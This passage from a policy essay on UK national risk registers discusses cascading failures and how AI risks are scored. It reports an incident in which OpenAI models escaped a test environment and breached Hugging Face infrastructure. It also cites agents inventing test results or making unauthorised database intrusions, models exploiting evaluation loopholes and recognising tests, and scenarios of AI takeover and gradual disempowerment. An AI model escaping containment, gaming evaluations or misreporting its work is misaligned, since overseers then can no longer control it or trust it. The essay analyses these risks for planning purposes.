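The joint probability quadruples, and the two-year figure, which the register would use for an attack, moves up one band. If the risk owner notices only one of the two effects, the score stays the same. This could easily happen if intelligence analysts study the attackers while engineers study the water system, and neither group knows the other has found the same trend.

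The effect is larger in longer chains. If a trend makes each of four steps 50% more likely, the whole chain becomes about five times as likely (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). But errors multiply in the same way. If experts overestimate both probabilities in the water example by a factor of two, their answer will be four times too high, an error as large as the effect of the trend. A one-point rise in the score is therefore good evidence of a trend only if the estimates behind it are fairly accurate.

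**An illustrative example: two risks with a shared driver.** Two risks can also be connected when neither causes the other. Suppose that each has an average chance of 5% a year. If they were independent, the chance of both in the same year would be 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. But suppose that both depend on the same driver, such as relations with a hostile state. In a calm year each risk has a 1% chance, in a tense year each has a 9% chance, and calm and tense years are equally common. Given the type of year, the two risks are independent, so the chance of both is:

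½ × (1% × 1%) + ½ × (9% × 9%) = 0.41%

This is about 1.6 times the figure for independent risks, although each risk still has the same 5% average and would have the same place on the matrix. With three such risks, the chance of all three occurring in one year is 0.0365%, almost three times the 0.0125% for independent risks.

A shared driver makes the two risks more likely to happen in the same year, so the chance that at least one happens falls slightly, from 9.75% to 9.59%. The country has slightly fewer years with an emergency but more years with two, which is worse for responders whose equipment and staff can cope with only one.

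If one of the risks happens, the chance of the other happening in the same year rises from 5% to 8.2% (0.41 ÷ 5), because the first event is a sign that the year is probably a tense one. The 11 acute risks linked to state threats may well be connected in this way, since a government that has decided to sabotage undersea cables is more likely than usual to attack power stations too.

### Telling the story of a cascade

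Narrative scenarios need no probabilities. A group of people from different organisations describes, step by step, how one failure might lead to others, and the main product is a list of links that none of them had noticed alone. Baroness Coussins, who chaired the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, gave The National an example in which a cyber attack causes a power cut, the power cut shuts down transport, and the shops soon run out of food. She added that nine retailers sell about 95% of the UK's food, so a failure at a few companies could affect most of the country.

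A story like this helps people see what they depend on. A supermarket manager might know how long the shop's generator would last, and a fuel supplier might know that its pumps need mains power, but they would have to talk to each other to realise that the generator could not be refilled during a power cut.

Scenarios are a poor guide to how likely a cascade is. Adding detail usually makes a scenario more convincing, but each extra step makes it less probable. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance that the first event leads to the last step is about 3%. The Academy notes that a detailed scenario may be almost certain not to happen exactly as described. It also warns that people who read a small set of scenarios may assume no other futures are likely.

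The methods work better together. Workshop participants can find links that no database contains, and a matrix or network map can record them. Analysts can then limit detailed probability work to the few chains that would do the most harm.

### Counting the same harm twice

Risk owners now have to include chronic risks in acute scenarios, which could lead officials to count some harm twice. Suppose floods would cost an average of £500 million a year in a stable climate, and climate change adds £100 million. The flood entry should then show £600 million. If a separate entry for climate change also includes the extra £100 million, the two entries will add up to £700 million. The same problem arises if the death tolls for antimicrobial resistance and for a pandemic both include people who die of resistant infections they catch during the pandemic.

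The overlap does no harm while people use the two documents for different purposes. A flood planner needs the full £600 million, and a climate official needs to know about the £100 million. The overlap matters when a minister adds up the entries or compares them to divide a budget. The CRA has no scores to add up, so the problem is small now. It would be larger in a table that listed both types of risk.

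One solution is to count each harm in only one entry. The acute entry would contain all the harm from floods, including the part due to climate change, and the chronic entry would contain only harm that does not come through an acute event. A note could show how much of the flood damage climate change had caused. The reverse would also work if every department followed the same rule.

Even a clear rule can't always divide the harm between two trends. In the water example, suppose hostile states double the number of attacks and a skills shortage doubles each attack's chance of success. Together they raise the yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.8%, an increase of 0.6 percentage points. Reversing either trend would lower it to 0.4%, so each department could truthfully claim that its programme would remove 0.4 points. The two claims add up to 0.8 points, more than the 0.6 points the trends added.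 Officials can avoid this double-counting by estimating the effect of both programmes together.

Acute risks can also overlap. In the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* describes a nationwide power cut that could severely disrupt all other critical systems. Its impact score therefore includes some loss of water supply, which also has its own entry. Adding the impacts of both entries would count some of that loss twice.

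### Cascades in the register and in Spain

The power entry is a cascade scored as one event. The eight linked scenarios in the 2026 edition add little, because they are probably not chains of events. Professional Security complained in its *UK risk register digest* that the word "cascading" appeared only twice in the 2023 edition, though an entry can describe knock-on effects without using the term. Still, the matrix has no score for the likelihood of the whole chain in which a cyber attack leads to a power cut and the power cut to a food shortage. UKHSA has gone a little further in health by making "combined events" one of the seven themes in its assessment.

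The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how fast failures can cascade. Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026), summarises the sequence from public sources. Disturbances on the transmission grid caused generators to disconnect, and the frequency of the supply fell while its voltage rose. More failures followed, and the whole system collapsed at 12:33:24, five seconds after the Iberian grid had fallen out of step with the rest of continental Europe.

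High voltage caused the failures to spread. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. Less power then flows through the transmission lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage further, so more generators disconnect. Automatic defences in both countries cut off some customers, the standard remedy when demand exceeds supply, but this could not stop the collapse because the problem was excess voltage.

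A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and its final report came out in March 2026 (Balkan Green Energy News, *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain Portugal blackout*, 2026). Several factors had to combine to cause the blackout. A model that starts with the failure of one asset, like the one for the National Infrastructure Commission, could therefore miss this kind of disaster even if all its links were correct.

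The grid collapsed too quickly for anyone to intervene, so engineers would have had to prevent the cascade in advance. The effects lasted much longer. *Energy Explained* (2025), from Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, reports that parts of the peninsula had no power for up to 19 hours, and that many homes, businesses and essential services were cut off or relied on backup supplies. Preparation makes a large difference at this stage, because a hospital with a working generator and enough fuel can stay open.

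The UK government used lessons from the blackout in its 2026 assessment of a national power outage, in which fuel distribution, water and communications would fail.

### Planning for the consequences

The government protects against unpredicted cascades mainly by planning for common consequences. Jarvis told Parliament in March 2026 that the resulting capabilities could manage the effects of "multiple, concurrent events". This approach avoids much of the modelling problem, because planners can prepare for a loss of water without knowing every chain of events that could cause it.

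But a cascade can also disable the planned response to a failure. The UK government suggests that schools, hospitals and care homes could stay open during a water failure if they received water by tanker or in bottles. If a power cut had caused the water failure, fuel distribution would probably have failed too, and the tankers might soon run out of fuel.

Common consequences can also hide competition for the same resources. If two plans rely on the same 50 tankers, both look adequate until the emergencies happen together. Analysts could find the shortage by adding up what all the plans require, without estimating the probability of any cascade. The UK Government reported in 2025 that the Cabinet Office had done substantial work to map existing response plans and capabilities for cascading impacts, to find and fill gaps. The guide to the 2026 register also advises organisations to check how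 their plans would work if power and water failed at the same time.

Common consequences are less useful for deciding what to do about the slow trends that make cascades more likely. In *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022), the UK Government announced a project to develop evidence, methods and tools for studying how long-term trends interact with some of the acute risks in the NSRA. By February 2024 it had paused the project. In a notice on the project's page, it referred to the new, separate assessment of chronic risks and promised interim results "in the near future".

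The decision to separate the two kinds of risk thus coincided with a pause in work on the connections between them, although the Academy had recommended keeping the two processes linked. The CRA's impact map, published 17 months after the notice, does some of that work by showing which trends affect which acute risks. But a risk owner deciding whether a trend should raise a score from 2 to 3 also needs an estimate of the size of the effect.

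## Where AI sits in national risk assessments

Risk owners now have to show how slow trends, including AI, affect acute events. In the foreword to the 2023 register, the UK Government listed AI among the technologies that are transforming the world and bringing both opportunities and risks. It classed AI as a chronic risk but accepted that some AI risks are acute.

CLTR objected that AI was nevertheless missing from the 89 acute risks in that edition. It gave accidents, cyber attacks, and misinformation and disinformation as examples of problems AI could make worse. These are all familiar problems that can occur without AI, so the government could have met most of the objection by changing existing scenarios, without adding a separate one for AI.

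### The entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The CRA's entry on AI focuses on frontier AI, although the UK government notes that many of the risks also apply to other systems. The entry's definition lists three "enduring challenges" from rapid progress: "outpacing safety measures", misuse, and disruption to society and the economy.

Most of the entry is about misuse and disruption. The misuses include convincing disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud, the production of child sexual abuse material, and data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful material into the data that a model learns from. The disruptions include biased decisions, lost jobs, lower income tax receipts, greater inequality and higher energy use. The government expects some businesses to use AI alongside their staff rather than replace them. It sees two main long-term uncertainties, which are how many jobs will disappear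 and whether countries will enter an AI arms race. An arms race would make a global agreement on misuse harder to reach.

The entry has much less on AI progress that outpaces safety measures. To judge this, a planner would need to know how fast AI is becoming more capable and how fast the protections are improving, but the entry gives a growth rate only for computing power. The three example mitigations are an AI laboratory in the NHS, a research programme on AI and cyber security, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and advises governments. The government describes their purpose but not how much they have improved safety.

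The compute figure is also dated. The government wrote in 2025 that the compute used to train AI models "is currently doubling every 3–4 months", but took this from a review published in 2023. That rate means growth of 8 to 16 times a year. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year, which is a doubling every five to six months. Over three years, compute would grow 512-fold at the slowest rate in the government's range, and 64- to 125-fold at Epoch AI's rates. Neither estimate measures danger directly, because better training methods can make a model more capable without extra compute.

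The entry links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the power of global technology companies, and harm to vulnerable people. The other two are acute. AI could help attackers carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks, and someone might use frontier AI to design a biological weapon, which would make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack more likely. The 2026 register has three entries for CBRN attacks, one of which is in the matrix's top band for impact.

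Evidence for the CBRN link grew within weeks of the CRA's publication. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by a charity that works on AI policy, describes warnings from two developers. On 1 August 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an "early warning threshold" for significantly helping a poorly resourced attacker to cause mass casualties. OpenAI gave similar warnings about ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Both companies were assessing what their models could do, not reporting attacks, but they had a commercial reason to play down the danger.

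The entry covers harms from people misusing AI, from faults such as biased data, and from economic change. It does not discuss loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the control of the people responsible for it. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jarvis did not say whether it would. He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the CRA covered it. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios.

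So the government thinks loss of control can be described in scenarios, as it describes floods and power cuts. But Jarvis did not say what happens in these scenarios, how likely they are, or whether they influence the planning assumptions that departments use to build emergency capabilities. If they do not, officials who work on AI policy may be preparing for an emergency that hospitals, police forces and local planners do not know about.

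### AI in the 2026 register

The UK government's guide to the 2026 register still gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk. Among the acute risks, AI appears mainly as a factor that changes other risks. The government says it continues to monitor how current and emerging AI capabilities affect the risks in the register. Its one example is cyber attack, where AI can automate the launch of attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people carry them out.

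Defence Online (2026) reports that AI is making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more widespread. A risk owner could reflect the greater sophistication in the impact score and both changes in the likelihood score. The guide does not give the size of either adjustment or the AI capability that officials assumed. A water company that reads it will learn that AI makes an attack more likely, but not whether the score covers only the models attackers have now or also better ones next year.

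The guide discusses AI together with three new entries on digital systems: a cyber attack on data infrastructure, disruption to that infrastructure, and "digital resilience failure". The last draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers. The matrix gives both the disruption and the digital resilience failure a 5–25% likelihood over five years and an impact of 4 out of 5.

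The CrowdStrike outage is relevant to AI, although AI did not cause it, because the country increasingly relies on technologies that can fail. If many hospitals and banks came to depend on the same AI model, a fault in it could stop them all from working on the same day, much as the faulty CrowdStrike update did. Plans for a digital resilience failure would then be useful even though they weren't written with AI in mind.

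None of the new risks in the guide is an emergency started by an AI system, and neither Defence Online nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions one in its coverage. The new edition therefore meets only part of CLTR's objection. It covers AI's effect on cyber attacks and adds an entry on interference in democracy, where disinformation would matter, though it does not link that entry to AI. It has little on how AI might cause or worsen accidents.

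Treating AI as a modifier works well when the emergency would look much the same without it. Engineers restoring a water supply need the same pumps and tankers whether a person or an AI model wrote the malicious code. The approach works less well for estimating the likelihood of an attack, because officials base that estimate partly on the attacker's intent.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident had the effects of a cyber attack, but it began with a failed safety precaution at a company with no apparent wish to attack anyone. An analyst who studied only hostile states and criminals would have missed it. It is unclear whether such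 an event belongs with malicious risks, which are assessed over two years, or with accidents, which are assessed over five.

### Scoring AI threats with the UK's method

Researchers in Australia have tried to score AI threats directly. Good Ancestors published its *AI Legislation Stress Test* in August 2025, after the Australian government asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist presenting the results, explains that the study applied the UK's risk assessment method to Australia, which has no national risk assessment of its own.

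The 64 experts worked in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. For each of five threats, they estimated the chance of at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it happened. They also judged whether the government's existing measures were adequate. The table shows the results Good Ancestors reports, as percentages of the experts.

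| Threat | What it means | Harm is "likely" (at least a 55% chance) | Harm would be "significant" or worse | Existing measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An AI agent pursues the user's goal incompetently, for example by inventing test results | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently does something its user did not want, such as breaking into a database | 47% | 43% | 80% |
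| Open-weight misuse | Someone removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model helps people carry out cyber attacks or build CBRN weapons | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | A system escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The threats experts thought most likely were generally not the ones they thought most severe. Most expected unreliable agents to cause harm within five years, but fewer than half thought the harm would be significant. Few thought loss of control was likely, yet 54% rated its potential harm as "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. The figure was 42% for dangerous capabilities, 17% for open-weight misuse, and 9% for unauthorised agent actions.

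The experts' top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release about the study. This threat ranked fairly high in both likelihood and catastrophic ratings, but first in neither. The Strategist gives its likelihood as 40–50% and its severity as 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion. The likelihood of loss of control was 10–20%.

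The experts behind these averages disagreed a lot. Although more than half rated loss of control as catastrophic, about a quarter did not rate it as even "significant", which starts at 41 deaths. They were probably imagining different events. One may have pictured a system that copies itself onto a few servers before engineers shut it down, and another a system that nobody can shut down. A detailed scenario, like the register's for a pandemic, would have removed some of that disagreement.

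The Strategist's article says that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences. The comparison of likelihood is better supported. The 10–20% is the chance of at least "moderate" harm, which requires only nine deaths or A$20 million in costs, so the chance of a catastrophe must be lower. If half of such cases were catastrophic, that chance would be 5–10%, still in the same likelihood band as the UK's pandemic scenario. Loss of control and the pandemic scenario are also both in the top impact band, but that band has no upper limit, so this is weak evidence that their consequences are similar.

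According to the same article, all five AI threats exceed traditional risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport. This comparison is also uneven, because an attack on public transport is a specific scenario, whereas "access to dangerous capabilities" includes every cyber attack or weapon that an AI model might help with. A broader category will nearly always look more likely. If the UK combined all its terrorism entries into one, that entry would also rise.

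The Australian study also assessed every threat over five years, whereas the UK assesses malicious threats over two. At a steady rate, a 40–50% chance over five years is an 18–24% chance over two, so dangerous capabilities would score 4 instead of 5 on the UK's likelihood scale. The study's bands for deaths have the same limits as the UK's but different labels, so 9–40 deaths is "moderate" harm in the study but only "limited" in the UK.

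It is also unclear whether the severity ratings refer to a single event or continuing harm. Good Ancestors defines them as the harm if the threat occurs, but the press release describes dangerous capabilities as killing 200–1,000 Australians a year. A single attack that killed 500 people would be an acute risk, while frequent small attacks that killed 500 people every year would be closer to a chronic one and would call for different preparations.

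### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers a wider range of AI risks. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts included staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers, university researchers and people who manage AI risks in large companies, according to the project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

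The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. They considered 24 risks from a catalogue that combines 74 earlier lists, and each scored only the risks within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally grave harm that is hard to count, such as the collapse of democracy around the world.

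The experts did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The next table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

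| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. For AI misalignment, the risk closest to loss of control, the experts' estimate fell by 8 percentage points to 9% with mitigations.

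The order of the top five risks means little because their average severity scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, a difference far too small to guide a budget. The results on mitigations are more useful. They suggest that the experts thought ordinary, affordable measures could remove nearly half of the danger from the worst risks. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

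The paper warns against combining the 18 probabilities, because the experts did not estimate the combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Some of the paper's risks also overlap. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyber attacks".

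### How much the scores can show

The selection of experts may have raised the scores. The Delphi study recruited 163 people from 826 invitations that the researchers could track, a response rate of 20%. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for such a survey, and to specialise in a particular danger. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

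Good Ancestors has argued for an Australian AI Act, and people who share its views may have been more willing to take part in its study. Alexander Saeri, the first author of the Delphi paper, also contributed to the Australian report, and Greg Sadler, who led the Australian report, is one of the Delphi paper's many authors. Because the two studies are not independent, agreement between them is weaker evidence.

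Experts also have no past frequencies from which to estimate the probability of the worst AI outcomes. Cybercrime has happened often enough to provide some basis for an estimate, but no AI system has yet killed a million people. The absence of such a disaster so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were 20% every five years, there would still be an 87% chance of three years without one, about the time between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of the Delphi study. Three years without a disaster are therefore almost as likely if the probability is 20% as if it is 0.1%. Experts in the Delphi study disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

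The wording of a scale can also change the answers. The Delphi researchers first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Even the higher threshold is much easier to reach than a million deaths. A scale that treats the two as equal values each death at $100,000, whereas rich countries commonly value preventing a death at millions of dollars.

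Losses of $100 billion over five years average $20 billion a year worldwide, which continuing fraud or cybercrime could cause without any single disaster. A "21% chance of catastrophe" may therefore include much harm that the UK would call chronic. A government could not enter the figure in the register as the likelihood of an emergency. It would first have to describe a particular event and estimate how likely it was to happen in the UK.

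A rough placement on a matrix, though, does not require very accurate estimates. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so they could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true figure for dangerous capabilities were 2% instead of 21.5%, its likelihood score on the UK's scale would fall by only one point, from 4 to 3. A catastrophic event with a score of 3 would still deserve a plan. The scores are accurate enough to justify writing detailed scenarios for the worst AI risks, but not to decide which of those risks should get the most money.

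The estimates also date quickly. Both groups of experts gave their answers in 2025, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That incident resembles the Australian study's example of an unauthorised action, in which an agent breaks into confidential databases. It also involved a system getting past its containment, which Good Ancestors says is one way a laboratory could lose control of a model. The incident does not by itself fulfil the experts' forecasts, which were about harm in Australia above a certain level, but they might well give different answers now that something they had to imagine has happened.

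More incident reports would help make up for the lack of data on past frequencies. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI told the public about the incident and reported it to the European Commission's AI Office. If developers did this consistently, analysts could count how often models escape their test environments and measure the damage that follows. They could then use data to estimate the likelihood of the early steps of a loss-of-control scenario. Only the later steps would be left to expert judgement, because there would still be no record of catastrophes.

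## AI progress that outpaces safety measures: acute, chronic or both

AI progress is "outpacing safety measures", as the CRA puts it, when AI systems gain abilities that could do harm faster than people build safeguards against them. This looks like a chronic risk because it has no start date. It also makes particular disasters more likely, and those would happen at a definite time, as acute risks do.

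### Two rates and the delay between them

Capabilities and safeguards have no common unit, so the easiest way to compare them is by how long each new dangerous ability exists before people have an adequate safeguard against it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI systems gain a dangerous ability every six months and that a safeguard against each one takes 18 months to build. If a new team starts work whenever an ability appears, the delay is always 18 months, and three abilities are unguarded at any time (18 ÷ 6). If a single team has to finish each safeguard before starting the next, the delay is 18 months for the first ability, 30 for the second and 42 for the third. AI progress strictly "outpaces" safety measures only in the single-team case, because the delay keeps growing.

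A constant delay can increase acute risks even if it never gets longer. If new abilities start to appear every three months, the separate teams will have six unguarded abilities at a time instead of three, although they work as fast as before. If each unguarded ability has an independent 2% chance a year of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident rises from 5.9% to 11.4% a year.

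### How fast each side is moving

One measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks that systems can do. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, compares two OpenAI models on software engineering. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that take people five minutes on average. GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, could do tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. The length increased 27-fold, doubling about every six months.

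According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, the length of coding tasks that AI agents complete reliably rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year.

Those figures end in 2025, but events in 2026 suggest that progress continued. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two advances that its researchers made with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other improved attacks on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. About four months later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Between the two announcements, OpenAI said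 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Progress on safeguards is harder to measure. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, but the number of plans doesn't measure how well they work, and most of the commitments are voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on safeguards, that three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards. Getting harmful answers out of a model has also become harder, although users sometimes still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

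Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes safety testing less reliable. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after a model's release. Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in February 2026 that the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "remains a critical challenge", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

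This is good evidence that safeguards are behind, but weaker evidence that they are falling further behind, because nobody has a measure of safety comparable to task length. Cryptography is one of the few areas where the delay can be measured in calendar time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to safer standards, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. People can evidently build some safeguards much faster once they know about the danger. But the new date covers only two companies with unusual expertise, and a hospital or a small bank may take far longer.

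*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI capabilities are outpacing people's ability to assess the risks reliably. It adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace, in which engineers estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Modern AI systems don't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and they may fail in ways their designers never considered. The paper therefore recommends estimates in broad bands, such as powers of ten, rather than precise probabilities. The UK's likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of five, are about as narrow as such estimates can support.

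### Update cycles

If task length kept doubling every six months, it would grow fourfold between annual editions of the register, 16-fold over the two-year window for malicious risks, and about 250-fold over the four years that could separate two editions of the CRA. These figures are illustrative and not a forecast, since Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A system that can work for twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous.

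The 2026 register appeared on 14 July. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month. OpenAI's announcement about Astra came seven weeks after the register, and the news about cryptography came less than five months after the register. Officials may already have included all this in the classified assessment, but a local planner who relies on the public edition has only the July scores.

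AI specialists have the same difficulty. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say they introduced shorter updates because one report a year was not enough. The first two came out less than six weeks apart, on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The full report of February 2026 still covers evidence only up to December 2025. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control and leave no clear way to regain it. That judgement was about the models of 2025 and needs revisiting after the intrusion into Hugging Face.

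Faster updates can't supply evidence that does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, and governments that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Intelligence agencies have chosen to warn early about cyber attacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their joint statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

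### When AI helps the defenders

AI also improves some safeguards, so it may increase a risk at first and reduce it later. In June 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a rapid study of AI and cyber security. They expect AI to favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time and skill an attack requires (reported in Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). Later, with enough investment and coordination, the advantage could move to defenders, who would use AI to find and repair weaknesses continuously.

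Suppose that a serious cyber attack would have a 2% chance of happening each year without AI. AI raises this to 4% for three years, after which better defences reduce it to 1%. These invented figures show how the answer depends on the assessment window.

| Window | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Five years | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Ten years | 18.3% | 17.5% |

An official using either of the UK's assessment windows would conclude that AI made the attack more likely, while one looking ten years ahead would conclude that AI made it less likely, and both would be right about the period they assessed. However, the later improvement described by the National Academies is conditional, and a government that counted on it without paying for better defences might never get it. Paul England, who co-wrote the study, said that the main task was to shorten the interval between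 the two periods.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Researchers who study the worst outcomes from AI make a distinction much like the one between acute and chronic risks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A "decisive" catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system, whose actions spread through every part of society too quickly for anyone to correct. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage, and together they weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

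Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fake content has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

This accumulative catastrophe is both chronic and acute. The cyber attack determines when the collapse happens, but how bad it is depends largely on the slow damage. An official who assessed only the attack would underestimate the harm, and assessing only the slow damage would leave them without a plan for the blackout.

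One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. This explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a reason to build better monitoring, with thresholds that give early warning, but does not say where to set them.

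The decisive route is weak in a different way, because arguments for a sudden AI takeover rarely spell out the physical steps (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). They usually hold that almost any goal would give a superintelligent system reasons to seek power, which would make disaster the default outcome. If that is correct, the missing steps have little bearing on whether disaster happens, but a risk owner needs them to write a scenario.

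*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a hostile superintelligence or a final shock. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them. That reason would be weaker if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI companies' profits.

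Competition drives the change, because firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that let AI make them faster. The winners can then use their wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of more automation. The economy might grow throughout, so the usual statistics would show no warning signs. In a mild version, people stay rich but lose their say over how society develops. In a severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford basic necessities.

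Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice this process and still be unable to stop it, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist in the others. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this too pessimistic. Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that slows the process, such as political opposition and open conflict. People have often redirected a technology instead of simply submitting to it.

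The disagreement is about whether people would keep enough power to resist. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and it would stop working if AI could do their jobs. Past resistance is therefore a better guide to the next few years than to a world in which human work has little economic value. Jedlička's objection makes gradual disempowerment less certain, and is also a reason to act while people still have that power.

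Jedlička also argues that fear of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists, much as customers who believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. This conflict would be an acute event, and it could happen even if the fear were mistaken.

Chin models sudden and gradual loss of control as separate pathways, each with a hazard, an event and a consequence.

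| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A superintelligent AI | AI systems that are good at many tasks |
| Event | It makes biological weapons and drones | They displace human labour |
| Consequence | Human extinction | People lose their autonomy |
| Where to intervene | Mainly early, by halting development near dangerous levels | Mainly later, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs |

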